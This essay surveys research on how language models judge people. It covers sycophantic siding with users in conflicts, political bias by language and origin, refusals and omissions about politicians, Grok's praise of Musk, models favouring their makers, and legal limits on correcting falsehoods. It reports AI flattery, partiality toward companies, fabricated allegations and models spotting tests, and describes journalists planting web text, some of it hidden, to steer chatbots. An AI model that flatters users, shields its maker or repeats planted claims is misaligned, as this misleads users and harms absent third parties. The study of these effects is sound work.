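Usually only one person in a dispute is talking to the model. If Doe complains about a colleague and the model agrees with her, the colleague's standing may suffer even though he never gave the model his account.

A model that finds the user blameless may be right rather than sycophantic. To distinguish the two, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues) used 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had decided that the person posting was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then judged the narrator of each version, answering only "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the conflicts.

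Clearing both people may be defensible in some of these conflicts. Reddit has a separate verdict for conflicts in which nobody is at fault, but the models could not choose it. The rewritten stories may also have left out or softened some details. But Reddit's users had sided with one person in each conflict, so a model that clears both people in nearly half of them often tells the one who behaved badly that he did nothing wrong.

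Klem and Peters repeated this test with newer models and found that the result depended heavily on whether they used a model's API or its consumer website. DeepSeek cleared both people in 82% of conflicts through the API but 43% on the website. ChatGPT cleared both more often on the website, by 24 percentage points.

Taking the user's side can also change how the user treats the other person. In one experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. According to the 2025 preprint, which *Science* later published, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a second experiment with invented conflicts, the differences were 62% and 28%. The researchers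 recorded only what people said they would do.

The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A model can therefore put an absent colleague at a disadvantage without ever criticising him, because it doesn't remind Doe that the colleague might have had a reason for what he did.

A one-sided account is still evidence, and a fair listener who heard Doe describe a colleague shouting at her would think somewhat less of him. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes a definition by Atwell and colleagues that counts a model's shift toward the user as sycophancy only to the extent that it exceeds the shift a rational listener would make on the same evidence. By that standard, a model may provisionally believe Doe's complaint, but it shouldn't lower its opinion of the colleague's research because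 he shouted.

The conflict experiments measured blame for a single incident, so they don't show whether a complaint changes a model's rating of the absent colleague's work. Researchers could test this by asking the model to rate the colleague's published record twice, once after the complaint and once without it.

### What do users notice?

Sycophancy describes a relation between people, but researchers usually measure it without asking people what they perceive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, where they found that none of the methods they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive sycophantic behaviour. They recommend that researchers who haven't measured these perceptions use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

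Experts don't fully agree on what counts as sycophancy either. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 94% considered it a significant problem in current systems. Most recognized open flattery as sycophantic, but they were divided over softened feedback and avoided criticism, which are probably the most important forms for someone who wants an honest opinion of their work. Research has also concentrated on other forms. Of 70 papers the team reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement on claims that can be checked, 12 with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and only one with subtler signs, such as holding the user to a lower standard.

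Some newer studies do ask people to judge the praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues had two teachers, who knew nothing about their measure, judge whether replies contained excessive praise. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45 on average. They agreed on much of the excessive praise, but people may still differ on whether a reply is flattering or merely kind.

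The evidence on conflicts suggests that users don't adjust enough for inflation, so it can do harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the *Science* study, neither telling people that the advice came from an AI nor making it sound neutral and machine-like protected them from its influence. Those participants were judging their own conduct, though, and someone reading a score for her CV might be more sceptical.

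### What if the user has a famous name?

None of these experiments had users introduce themselves by a real, well-known name. Rilke and Sliwka used the names of real executives, but only as people the user asked about. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave their users roles, such as engineer or therapist, and took the conflicts from anonymous Reddit posts. It is therefore unclear whether a model rates a laureate more highly when the user claims to be that laureate than when the user only mentions the name.

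A famous user could benefit from both the prestige effect and inflation. But under the formula for deserved praise, an eminent chemist deserves less praise than a student for the same good abstract, because people expect more of her. A model that followed this formula would praise her less. It also can't tell whether the user is really that chemist, so it might discount the claim.

Researchers could test this by having a model rate the same record under a famous name and an unknown one, presenting it under each name once as the user's and once as a stranger's. In an invented example, the record might score 7.6 as an unknown stranger's and 8.4 as an unknown user's, compared with 8.3 and 9.0 under the famous name. The prestige effect would then be 0.7 for a stranger's record, and inflation would be 0.8 for the unknown user and 0.7 for the famous one. The difference in inflation could be misleading,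 because a score of 8.3 out of 10 has less room to rise than 7.6.

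## How do models rate politicians and their own makers?

Suppose Jane Doe leaves soil chemistry and wins a seat in parliament. Her supporters and opponents may agree on how she cast every vote and still disagree about whether she is a good politician. Soil chemists could at least try to settle how good her papers were, but no panel has the authority to settle that question about her politics. Researchers who study how models treat politicians therefore mostly compare results between models, between languages, or between figures of the left and the right.

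The companies that build models also have an interest in how their models describe certain people, especially their own chief executives. A chatbot that praises its owner to millions of users gives him publicity that most people can't get.

### A description first, then a score

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared how 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East describe 3,991 political figures. The researchers took the names from Pantheon, a database of historical figures built from Wikipedia, and kept people born after 1850 who had a Wikipedia summary in all six official UN languages. About 60% were politicians, military figures, activists, diplomats or political scientists, and the rest were people such as writers and business owners who were famous enough to matter politically.

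In each test, the researchers first made a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", the contractor who leaked secrets of American surveillance. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model chose from five answers ranging from "very negative" to "very positive", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Claude rated its description of Snowden as "neutral".

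The first step resembles what ordinary users do, and it gives the model no hint that its answer will be checked for an opinion. In early trials, the researchers also asked directly for a moral evaluation, and the models often refused.

Another model, GPT-4o, compared each description with the person's Wikipedia summary. This check removed about 14% of the answers, because the model being tested had refused or described someone else. The researchers deliberately made the check loose about details such as dates and places, so a description with an invented degree could still pass. They also dropped unusable scores. If fewer than half the models had given a valid answer about a person in a particular language, they dropped all answers about that person in that language. Of 307,307 answers, 257,417 remained.

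The models also used the scale differently. Answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive on average than those in other languages, which may reflect politeness in the training text or the choice of people. The researchers therefore looked at relative differences. They had GPT-4 label each person with up to 61 tags, such as support for human rights or criticism of the European Union, and averaged the scores for each tag. If one model averages 0.80 for human rights advocates and 0.70 for nationalists, and another averages 0.90 and 0.85, the second rates both groups higher but favours the advocates by a smaller margin.

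### What changes with language and origin

The language of the question affected the scores. In Chinese, the models were relatively favourable to figures who supported China and very negative about its critics. In Russian, they were more favourable to supporters of Russia and to critics of the United States and the European Union. In English, French and Spanish, they gave similar scores and favoured people associated with human rights, equality and environmental protection.

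Models from different regions were divided in broadly similar ways, and the gap widened when the models answered in their own region's language. American models answering in English gave much higher scores to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher scores to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

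Part of the difference between regions may come from language, because the researchers questioned each model only in the languages it supports. They tested the Russian models in English and Russian and most of the Chinese ones in English and Chinese, but GPT-4o in all six languages.

Their comparison of American models in English avoids this problem. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people associated with progressive values. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority.

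The study's title goes further than its evidence. Buyl and colleagues did not survey the models' builders, so they could compare the results only with what outsiders believe about the companies. Some results match those beliefs, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models were more like Grok than like Gemini, which few people would guess from the companies' reputations. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, was more careful when Dolan interviewed him for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026). He said that the models' views match what people commonly perceive as their creators' views, and that the effects may be relatively small in isolation.

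Having each model score its own description adds another uncertainty. If two models write equally neutral paragraphs about a nationalist but one is more likely to detect hostility in such text, their scores will differ even though a user who reads only the paragraphs would see no difference.

### Figures of the left and the right

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) tested whether models favour one political side by having them comment on 290 public figures, including American presidents, senators, governors, judges and journalists, and leaders of other Western countries. GPT-4o mini marked the tone of the comments as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). Chatbots tended to write more positively about people left of centre. Their tone toward people right of centre also varied more.

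The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the work. The findings on tone do not depend on the publisher's politics, since anyone can repeat the test. A bigger concern is that a single model scored all the comments and may itself be biased.

Rozado combined the tone scores with three other measures, including policy recommendations and political questionnaires. On the combined measure, Grok was among the least politically biased chatbots but still leaned moderately left. This is consistent with Buyl and colleagues placing Grok on the conservative side of the American models they tested, because a model can be to the right of its competitors and still write more warmly about the left.

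Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested whether a politician's name changes how a model labels a sentence that already contains the answer. They collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 openly available models in English, Russian and Chinese, covering countries and companies as well as 984 politicians. For example, the sentence "Financial disclosures revealed that X maintained undisclosed business ties" should be labelled a conflict of interest, whoever X is. Other sentences concerned leadership, policy intentions and a text's attitude toward a politician.

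The researchers gave each possible label a weight, positive for desirable labels and negative for undesirable ones. A politician's score in a sentence is the average weight, calculated from the model's probabilities in the same way as Macharla Vasu and colleagues' average ratings of papers. The researchers then compared each politician with all the others in the same sentence:

bias = (score − average score) / standard deviation

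For example, suppose politicians' scores in the sentence about business ties average −0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A senator who scores −0.85 then has a bias of −0.5.

Politicians from the left to the centre had an average bias of +0.040 across all sentences, and those on the right and far right had −0.052. That gap is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and scores varied much more between individuals. Donald Trump scored −0.87 and Silvio Berlusconi −0.63, while Jacinda Ardern scored +0.55 and Alexei Navalny +0.50. Women averaged +0.075 and men −0.019. In the sentences about leadership, women had all ten of the highest scores, although they made up only about a fifth of the list. Far-right politicians scored slightly better than others in those sentences, so the political gap depends on the task.

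Elbouanani and colleagues found that right-wing politicians also scored lower in Russian and Chinese. Language mattered more in the test by Buyl and colleagues, probably because a model can choose which facts to include when it writes freely about a person, but not when it labels a sentence.

### Where does the lean come from?

The studies disagree about which stage of training produces a political lean. Rozado found only a mild lean in models before post-training, but those models often write incoherently, which could hide a stronger one. Elbouanani and colleagues found the same pattern of bias before and after post-training, though it was weaker afterwards, which suggests that the lean starts in the training text. Bladon's *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training and reports that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

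Rozado's results show at least that later training can reverse a model's political lean. He included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, given extra training on politically slanted text, and each wrote more warmly about the side its training text favored.

Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Buyl and colleagues, for example, published in a journal in 2026 but had questioned the models in late 2024. Newer models won't necessarily be more even-handed. Elbouanani and colleagues found slightly larger biases in newer Qwen models than in older ones of the same size, although that result combines politicians with countries and companies.

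### What would equal treatment mean?

A model that writes more harshly about one politician than another may be describing a worse record. Suppose two parties each have 100 members of parliament, and ten members of the first and two of the second have corruption convictions. A model writes negatively about those twelve people and neutrally about everyone else. If negative text scores −1 and neutral text scores 0, the model's average tone is −0.10 for the first party and −0.02 for the second. These averages would suggest bias even though the model applied the same rule to everyone. To make them equal, it would have to be lenient toward some of the convicted members or write unfairly about some of the others.

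This objection applies to Rozado's comparison, which doesn't adjust for what the 290 people have done. It also applies to the two-step test. An accurate account of a dictator's crimes sounds negative, so a low score may come from the facts the model stated and not from its opinion. The test also can't separate a model's own opinion of someone from its report of their reputation. A paragraph that says "most voters disapprove of her" may be accurate and still sound negative.

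Buyl and colleagues avoid part of the problem by not calling any model neutral. They argue that people's ideas of neutrality depend on their culture and politics, and De Bie told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". This is reasonable for the question of whether Margaret Thatcher was a good prime minister, but it goes too far if it covers every statement about her. A model that gets her election results wrong is wrong from any political viewpoint. A model can also apply a standard inconsistently, for example by calling the same kind of conviction "serious" for one politician and "controversial" for another.

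The sentences used by Elbouanani and colleagues address much of the objection, because the text determines the correct label and the politician's past should not matter. But their scores show only that models treat names unequally, not which treatment is correct. In the sentence about undisclosed business ties, the correct label is negative, so a politician with a bias of −0.5 may be scored more accurately than one with +0.5. Right-wing politicians may get harsher labels than the text warrants in some sentences, while left-wing politicians get milder ones in others.

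These tests also measure tone and labels, so they don't cover invented crimes, over which some political activists have gone to court.

### Refusing to answer and leaving things out

A model can also treat people unequally by refusing to discuss some of them. If a chatbot describes every foreign head of state but declines to discuss its own country's president, it shields him from criticism and keeps users from learning what he has done. The two-step test's scores don't reflect this because Buyl and colleagues had to discard refusals. In one case, the Russian model GigaChat changed the subject when asked to score its description of Navalny.

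In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) re-examined those answers to see what was missing. They used 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 people with direct political roles. The models refused 3.3% of the time overall, but the refusals were concentrated among particular people and languages.

The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused questions about people born in Russia most often, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused questions about people born in China more often than questions about others. With Google's default safety filters on, Gemini refused questions about people from the United States and other developed countries most often. Many other models, including Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, showed no clear tendency to refuse questions about people from their own country.

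The form of a refusal gives some evidence of its cause. An error message or an identical stock reply to different questions suggests a filter outside the model. A refusal in varied wording more likely comes from the model's training. Some replies counted as refusals said only that the model had no information about the person, which may have been true. Noels and colleagues call all of this "censorship", without implying that anyone intended it.

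Omissions are harder to identify, because every short biography leaves out most of a person's life. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. They looked at crimes under international law, human rights, and the United Nations' development goals. In English, for example, at least 80% of the models linked each of 310 people from one group of developed countries to a particular crime. GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them.

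Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it had a high rate of omissions about them, and users are less likely to notice an omission than a refusal. The evidence for those omissions is thin. The models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 people born in China, and Wenxiaoyan's answers were shorter than average, which left less room for details. Most of the models were Western, so the 80% standard partly measures agreement with Western models.

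### What Grok said about Elon Musk

In November 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, noticed that Grok praised him extravagantly. It called him the "undisputed pinnacle of holistic fitness" and rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. Grok frequently ranked Musk above other public figures regardless of the category, according to The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron* (2025).

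Some answers were based on real accomplishments. When the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked Grok to name the greatest person in history, it chose Musk and cited reusable rockets, electric cars and brain implants, according to MobileSyrup. Musk's companies have worked on all three, but that doesn't prove he is the greatest person in history. Grok also called him a better film star than Tom Cruise, a claim his accomplishments don't support.

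Musk wrote that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me", as quoted in Newswav's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok ranks him as world history's greatest human*. Adversarial prompting means wording a request to push a model into behaviour its maker doesn't want. This may explain some of the posts, since users who had noticed the pattern had a reason to look for absurd examples. It does not explain the reply to Suzdaltsev well, because his reported question did not mention Musk.

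Many of the posts later disappeared. By that Friday, Grok had stopped answering questions that compared Musk with other people, according to Moore, who covered the story for the British broadcaster LBC. This doesn't establish why Grok had favoured him, since a system prompt, post-training, or posts by Musk's admirers on X could each produce such answers.

The cause of an earlier episode is clearer. In February 2025, xAI's head of engineering, Igor Babuschkin, acknowledged a change to Grok's system prompt about sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) cites this as a case of a company directly shaping a model's views. A user who asked Grok who spread misinformation could have received an answer that left out evidence about the two men, and would have had no way of knowing.

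In another episode that year, Grok looked up Musk's posts on X before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Using his opinions to shape its answer gave one man's views unusual weight, but it was different from praising him.

These incidents involve one company and came to public attention because they were embarrassing. They can't show how often Grok favours Musk in ordinary use, or whether other companies' models favour their own chief executives in less obvious ways.

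### Tests on several companies' chief executives

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran a controlled test with three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They gave a model two of the names and a list of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked it to write one name after each word. A model with no preference would favour each man half the time.

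GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not reliably identify themselves when queried through the programming interface. The researchers could therefore use the system prompt to assign a model either its true identity or a competitor's. They ran 240 queries for each version.

| Model and preference | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% |
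| GPT-4o: Altman over Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini: Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

Telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT raised Altman's share by 29 points against Pichai and 14 points against Amodei. But GPT-4o still preferred Pichai to Altman, the head of its own company. Gemini preferred Pichai almost regardless of what it was told, and only one of its two small shifts was statistically significant. Lehr and colleagues think the models generally prefer whichever man is better known.

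The same model gave different answers under different identities, so what it had learned about Altman in training can't explain the shift. A single line naming the model was enough to cause it. Companies usually include such a line in their chatbots' system prompts, so the chatbots people use may show more of this favour than a model without that line.

Lehr and colleagues also tested a more practical decision than choosing words for a name. They had a model rate a candidate for a marketing job who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated the candidate 5.17 out of 7 if she had praised GPT and 4.98 if she had praised Gemini. When it was told that it was Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. These differences are small, but a candidate's opinion of a chatbot should have little effect on whether she gets the job. In repeats of several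 of these tests, an instruction to be neutral barely reduced the bias.

### How models discuss their makers' scandals

Finke and Casper used newer models and more realistic questions, but most of the questions were about companies. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked 25 kinds of question, such as whether a story was accurate or whether the company should change its leadership. One of the 25 kinds was about how the story reflected on the chief executive. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company.

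A company's scandals may be milder than its competitors', so the researchers compared each model's answers with other models' answers about the same stories. In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 1, Grok averages 0.50 on stories about xAI and 0.45 on stories about other companies, a difference of +0.05. Other companies' models average 0.40 on the xAI stories and 0.50 on the rest, a difference of −0.10. Grok's partiality is the first difference minus the second, 0.05 − (−0.10) = 0.15. The actual calculation also adjusted for the question and for the model that scored the answer.

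| Company | Partiality toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

Only the first four of the seven results are statistically significant. The xAI result is consistent with the incidents involving Musk, but it measures how Grok discusses bad news about the company, not how highly Grok rates Musk. Finke and Casper did not report separate results for the question about chief executives.

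One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts. When asked whether a user should treat xAI differently because of it, Grok 4.3 said no and counted xAI's response in the company's favour.

This method judges each company's models against other companies' models, so it can't show which are right. If the other models are too harsh on xAI, a fair answer from Grok would look biased in xAI's favor. Such harshness is less likely to explain all four results, because each company's models would have to be fair to their maker while the others were unfair to it.

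The newest models from these four companies were among the least partial. They may have improved, or just been better at recognizing a test. Claude sometimes wrote that a story looked like a test of whether it would accept false documents. Claude models questioned whether a story was real in about 22% of answers about Anthropic and 9% of answers about other companies. Some of the stories dated from after the models' training, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

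A company might train a model to protect its reputation deliberately, or do so accidentally, for example by including its employees' writing in the training text. Finke and Casper also consider whether a model could develop this goal without anyone intending it, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The identity effect that Lehr and colleagues found might contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and Qwen also preferred their own names in the word test, while Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no partiality in Finke and Casper's experiment. However, Finke and Casper's questions did not tell the models who had made them, so some models may have treated their own maker as just another company.

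Models don't favour their makers in every task. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities), and varied which company the question mentioned. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave OpenAI no advantage, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9% lower when the company was Google.

Answers from two recent Claude models sometimes included a warning that Anthropic had made the model and that users should read its analysis with that in mind. No other model in Finke and Casper's test did this. The warning gives readers a reason to look for a second opinion, though it doesn't remove the partiality. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use models from more than one company. A rival company's model is a useful check on praise for Altman or Musk, but less useful for judging a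 politician, because models from different companies often share the same leanings.

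## Can people change or correct what models say about them?

Suppose a chatbot falsely says that a journal retracted one of Jane Doe's papers. She can publish accurate information and wait for models to pick it up, or she can ask the company behind the chatbot to correct the answer. Publishing can change some answers within a day, but people can spread falsehoods the same way. Companies are usually slower, and because they can't reliably correct a single fact inside a model, they sometimes stop the chatbot from mentioning the person at all.

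### Two journalists who changed their own answers

In February 2023, Kevin Roose of The New York Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. Other companies' chatbots later described Roose with suspicion or hostility. Meta's Llama 3 produced the words "I hate Kevin Roose", according to Longreads, a site that recommends long articles.

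In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 2024), Roose suggested that the models had learned to link his name with the downfall of a well-known chatbot and "saw me as a threat". A simpler explanation is that much of the text about Roose after February 2023 discussed that one episode, and models tend to continue in the tone of their training text. Nobody has tested either explanation.

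The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* describes how Roose took advice from experts and added flattering text about himself to his own website, some of it invisible to human visitors. Within days, chatbots wrote about him more warmly. He couldn't be sure that his changes were the reason, since chatbots' answers vary anyway and he had no comparison journalist whose website stayed the same. He had also planted the claim that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. ChatGPT mentioned the prize but described it as a joke. The mention is better evidence than the warmer tone that his changes affected ChatGPT's answers, because a claim that odd almost certainly came from his page.

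In 2026, Thomas Germain of the BBC ran a cleaner test by publishing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Writing the article took about 20 minutes, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim, but Claude did not. Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website gets little traffic and that he had been told people were doing this all over the internet.

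Germain had chosen a subject that almost nobody searches for, so no other page contradicted his. His test shows that one page can influence what models say when nothing contradicts it, but not that one page can overturn an established reputation. Doe's page might have no competition if she declared herself the leading authority on phosphorus in one Scottish valley, but it would compete with millions of others if she declared herself the greatest living scientist. Someone with a grudge could also take advantage of the lack of other pages by publishing the only one about her supposed retraction. As with recognition, people with plenty of text about them are better protected.

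Harrison Dupré's *Shady Firms Say They're Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things* draws on Roose's reporting to describe businesses and consultants that try to make chatbots favour their clients. When a chatbot calls someone "widely respected", it may therefore be because a consultant was paid to influence what it says.

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues studied the effect more systematically in *GEO* (2023). They rewrote web pages that a search-based system used as sources, then measured how prominently each page featured in the answer. Some rewrites raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, and pages that ranked low in the search results tended to gain the most. Because the study measured how much of an answer came from a page, it doesn't show how far a rewrite would change a model's judgment of a person.

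### Why some answers change in days and others in months

Roose and Germain saw results quickly because some chatbots fetch web pages while answering. Search engines revisit the web constantly, so a new page can appear in their results within hours. If the page disappears, its influence on those answers should fade.

Stored knowledge changes only when a company trains a model on newer text. The company stops collecting text at some date, then trains and tests the model for months before releasing it. If Doe corrects her staff page in March and the next model's text ends in January, she has to wait for the model after that. Even then, old copies of the error may outnumber the corrected page. Roose's edits could therefore change only the answers of systems that searched the web or of models trained later, not what Llama 3 had already learned about him.

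New text can have a large effect once it enters training, as it probably did for the physicists who gained a Wikipedia page between two generations of Claude. A falsehood can enter the same way, and taking down the page later doesn't remove the falsehood from a model already trained on it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that text a model memorizes is "memorialized in the language model".

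### Why a company can't delete one fact

A language model has no file on a person that an employee could edit. Each adjustment during training depends on all the earlier ones, so one document's influence is spread across the whole model and mixed with that of the other training data. OpenAI gave this explanation to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated ChatGPT with three provincial regulators. The company said that reversing the training to remove particular information is not currently feasible, and that it keeps no record of which data changed which of the model's numbers.

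It is also difficult to find the relevant text. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a complaint from a Dutch resident who asked OpenAI what data about them it had used in training. OpenAI replied that it had no index by person. It could search for something specific, such as a verified email address, but would miss other passages about the same person. OpenAI found no instance of the address and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The regulator treated the complaint as settled after the complainant did not reply to its last letter.

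Filtering future training text can't remove a claim that a model made up, because no document contains it. If a model invents a retraction for Doe by following the usual pattern of such stories, the next model might still invent one even if OpenAI deleted every page about her from the training text. Deleting true text could even make this more likely, because the model might still recognize her name but have fewer facts about her.

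OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it may instead correct an error by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples. This can make the false answer less likely, but the regulators accepted that it may be almost impossible to guarantee that the answer never returns. A user could still get the same falsehood by asking about Doe in another language or asking for a list of scientists with retracted papers.

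### What happens when a company blocks a name

When OpenAI can't correct an error, it can put the person's name or other verified details on a blocklist. One filter checks what users type and another checks what ChatGPT is about to show them. If either finds a match, ChatGPT doesn't give the answer. The filters block the falsehood without changing the model, which could still produce it.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT's replies broke off with an error message when it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with a few other names, including Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely accused both men of wrongdoing. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again. The abrupt endings suggest a filter outside the model, since a model trained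 to decline would normally finish its sentence.

A filter that matches only a name can't distinguish between people who share it. The name David Mayer, for example, belonged to a theatre historian in Manchester and is also part of the name of the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild. If OpenAI blocked "Jane Doe" at the chemist's request, ChatGPT would also stop naming a novelist called Jane Doe, who hadn't been consulted. The filter would also block every true statement that named the chemist, including those about her doctorate, papers and prizes. A user who asked for experts on phosphorus might get a list without her, or a reply that stopped when it reached her name.

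Blocking a chatbot's answers about a person can suit a private individual whom it calls a murderer, since he may not want to appear in its answers anyway. But a block would harm a scientist who depends on colleagues finding her work. It can also harm the public, because it would hide a politician's real conviction along with any invented ones. OpenAI says it may therefore refuse to remove information about public figures, and it generally decides who is one by checking for a Wikipedia page. By that test, a local councillor with a real conviction but no page might count as a private person. The Canadian regulators did not obtain enough evidence to judge how well the process works.

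People with common names may be unable to get errors fixed, because OpenAI corrects or blocks information only if it can verify that the information relates to the person making the request. When it can't, it will say whether the name appears in its training data but leave the error in place. This rule protects people who share a name from each other's requests, but it also excludes people whom a model is especially likely to confuse with someone else. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how often verification succeeds.

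### Narrower blocks and forced searches

OpenAI can now block a single detail about a public figure, such as a wrong date of birth, and leave the rest of the answer alone, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). A block can therefore remove much less information about a well-known person. The regulators describe the tool only for public figures, so Doe might not qualify unless OpenAI considers her one.

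When someone requests a correction, OpenAI can also nudge ChatGPT to search the web whenever anyone asks about that person, and to answer from what it finds. OpenAI asserted that this effectively addresses the risk of inaccurate answers, and the federal regulator accepted the nudge, together with the other measures, as an adequate way to correct them. This should help Doe if her staff page is accurate and easy to find. But if the most prominent page confuses her with someone else, as happened to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, or comes from someone using Germain's trick, the search could replace an old error with a new one. The regulators report no test of how often the nudge produces a correct answer about the person who complained.

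Canadian privacy regulators found that OpenAI had not given people an adequate way to correct or delete information about themselves. Their findings concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has retired. The company has since introduced a tool that masks names and other personal details in training text. This should reduce how much its newer models learn about private people, although the company still keeps the unfiltered text. The federal regulator considers the whole matter conditionally resolved. Its counterparts in British Columbia and Alberta do not, because they found that OpenAI never had valid consent to collect the data, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*.

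### Withdrawing a whole model

On 31 October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive about Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. When a user asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, Gemma's answer included a made-up allegation by a state trooper during a 1987 election campaign, according to TechCrunch's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*. Blackburn wrote that none of it was true and that the campaign took place in 1998. The answer also included links to news articles, none of which supported the story.

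Google announced within hours that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, notes that Google was vague about the reason, though the timing points to the letter. Google said it had not intended consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. That is relevant to how people should use the model, but the allegation was still false.

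The withdrawal affected everyone who used Gemma through that website, including people whose work had nothing to do with Blackburn, and it left the model unchanged. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still reach Gemma through Google's programming interface. Google also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Three weeks later Blackburn wrote again to say that Google had failed to respond meaningfully, according to her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). Most people who find a falsehood about themselves can't expect a letter to get a model withdrawn from even one website.

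### The right to accurate data in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union and Norway legal rights over what companies record about them. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 lets people demand a correction, known as the right to rectification, and Article 15 lets them ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from. They can complain to a national regulator without suing, and a written complaint may also help in a later lawsuit by showing that the company knew of the error.

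The Austrian privacy group noyb first tested these rights against OpenAI in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong birthday for a public figure, who later confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024). The single-detail block that OpenAI later described in Canada seems designed for this kind of error. The complaint went from Austria to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office, and was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

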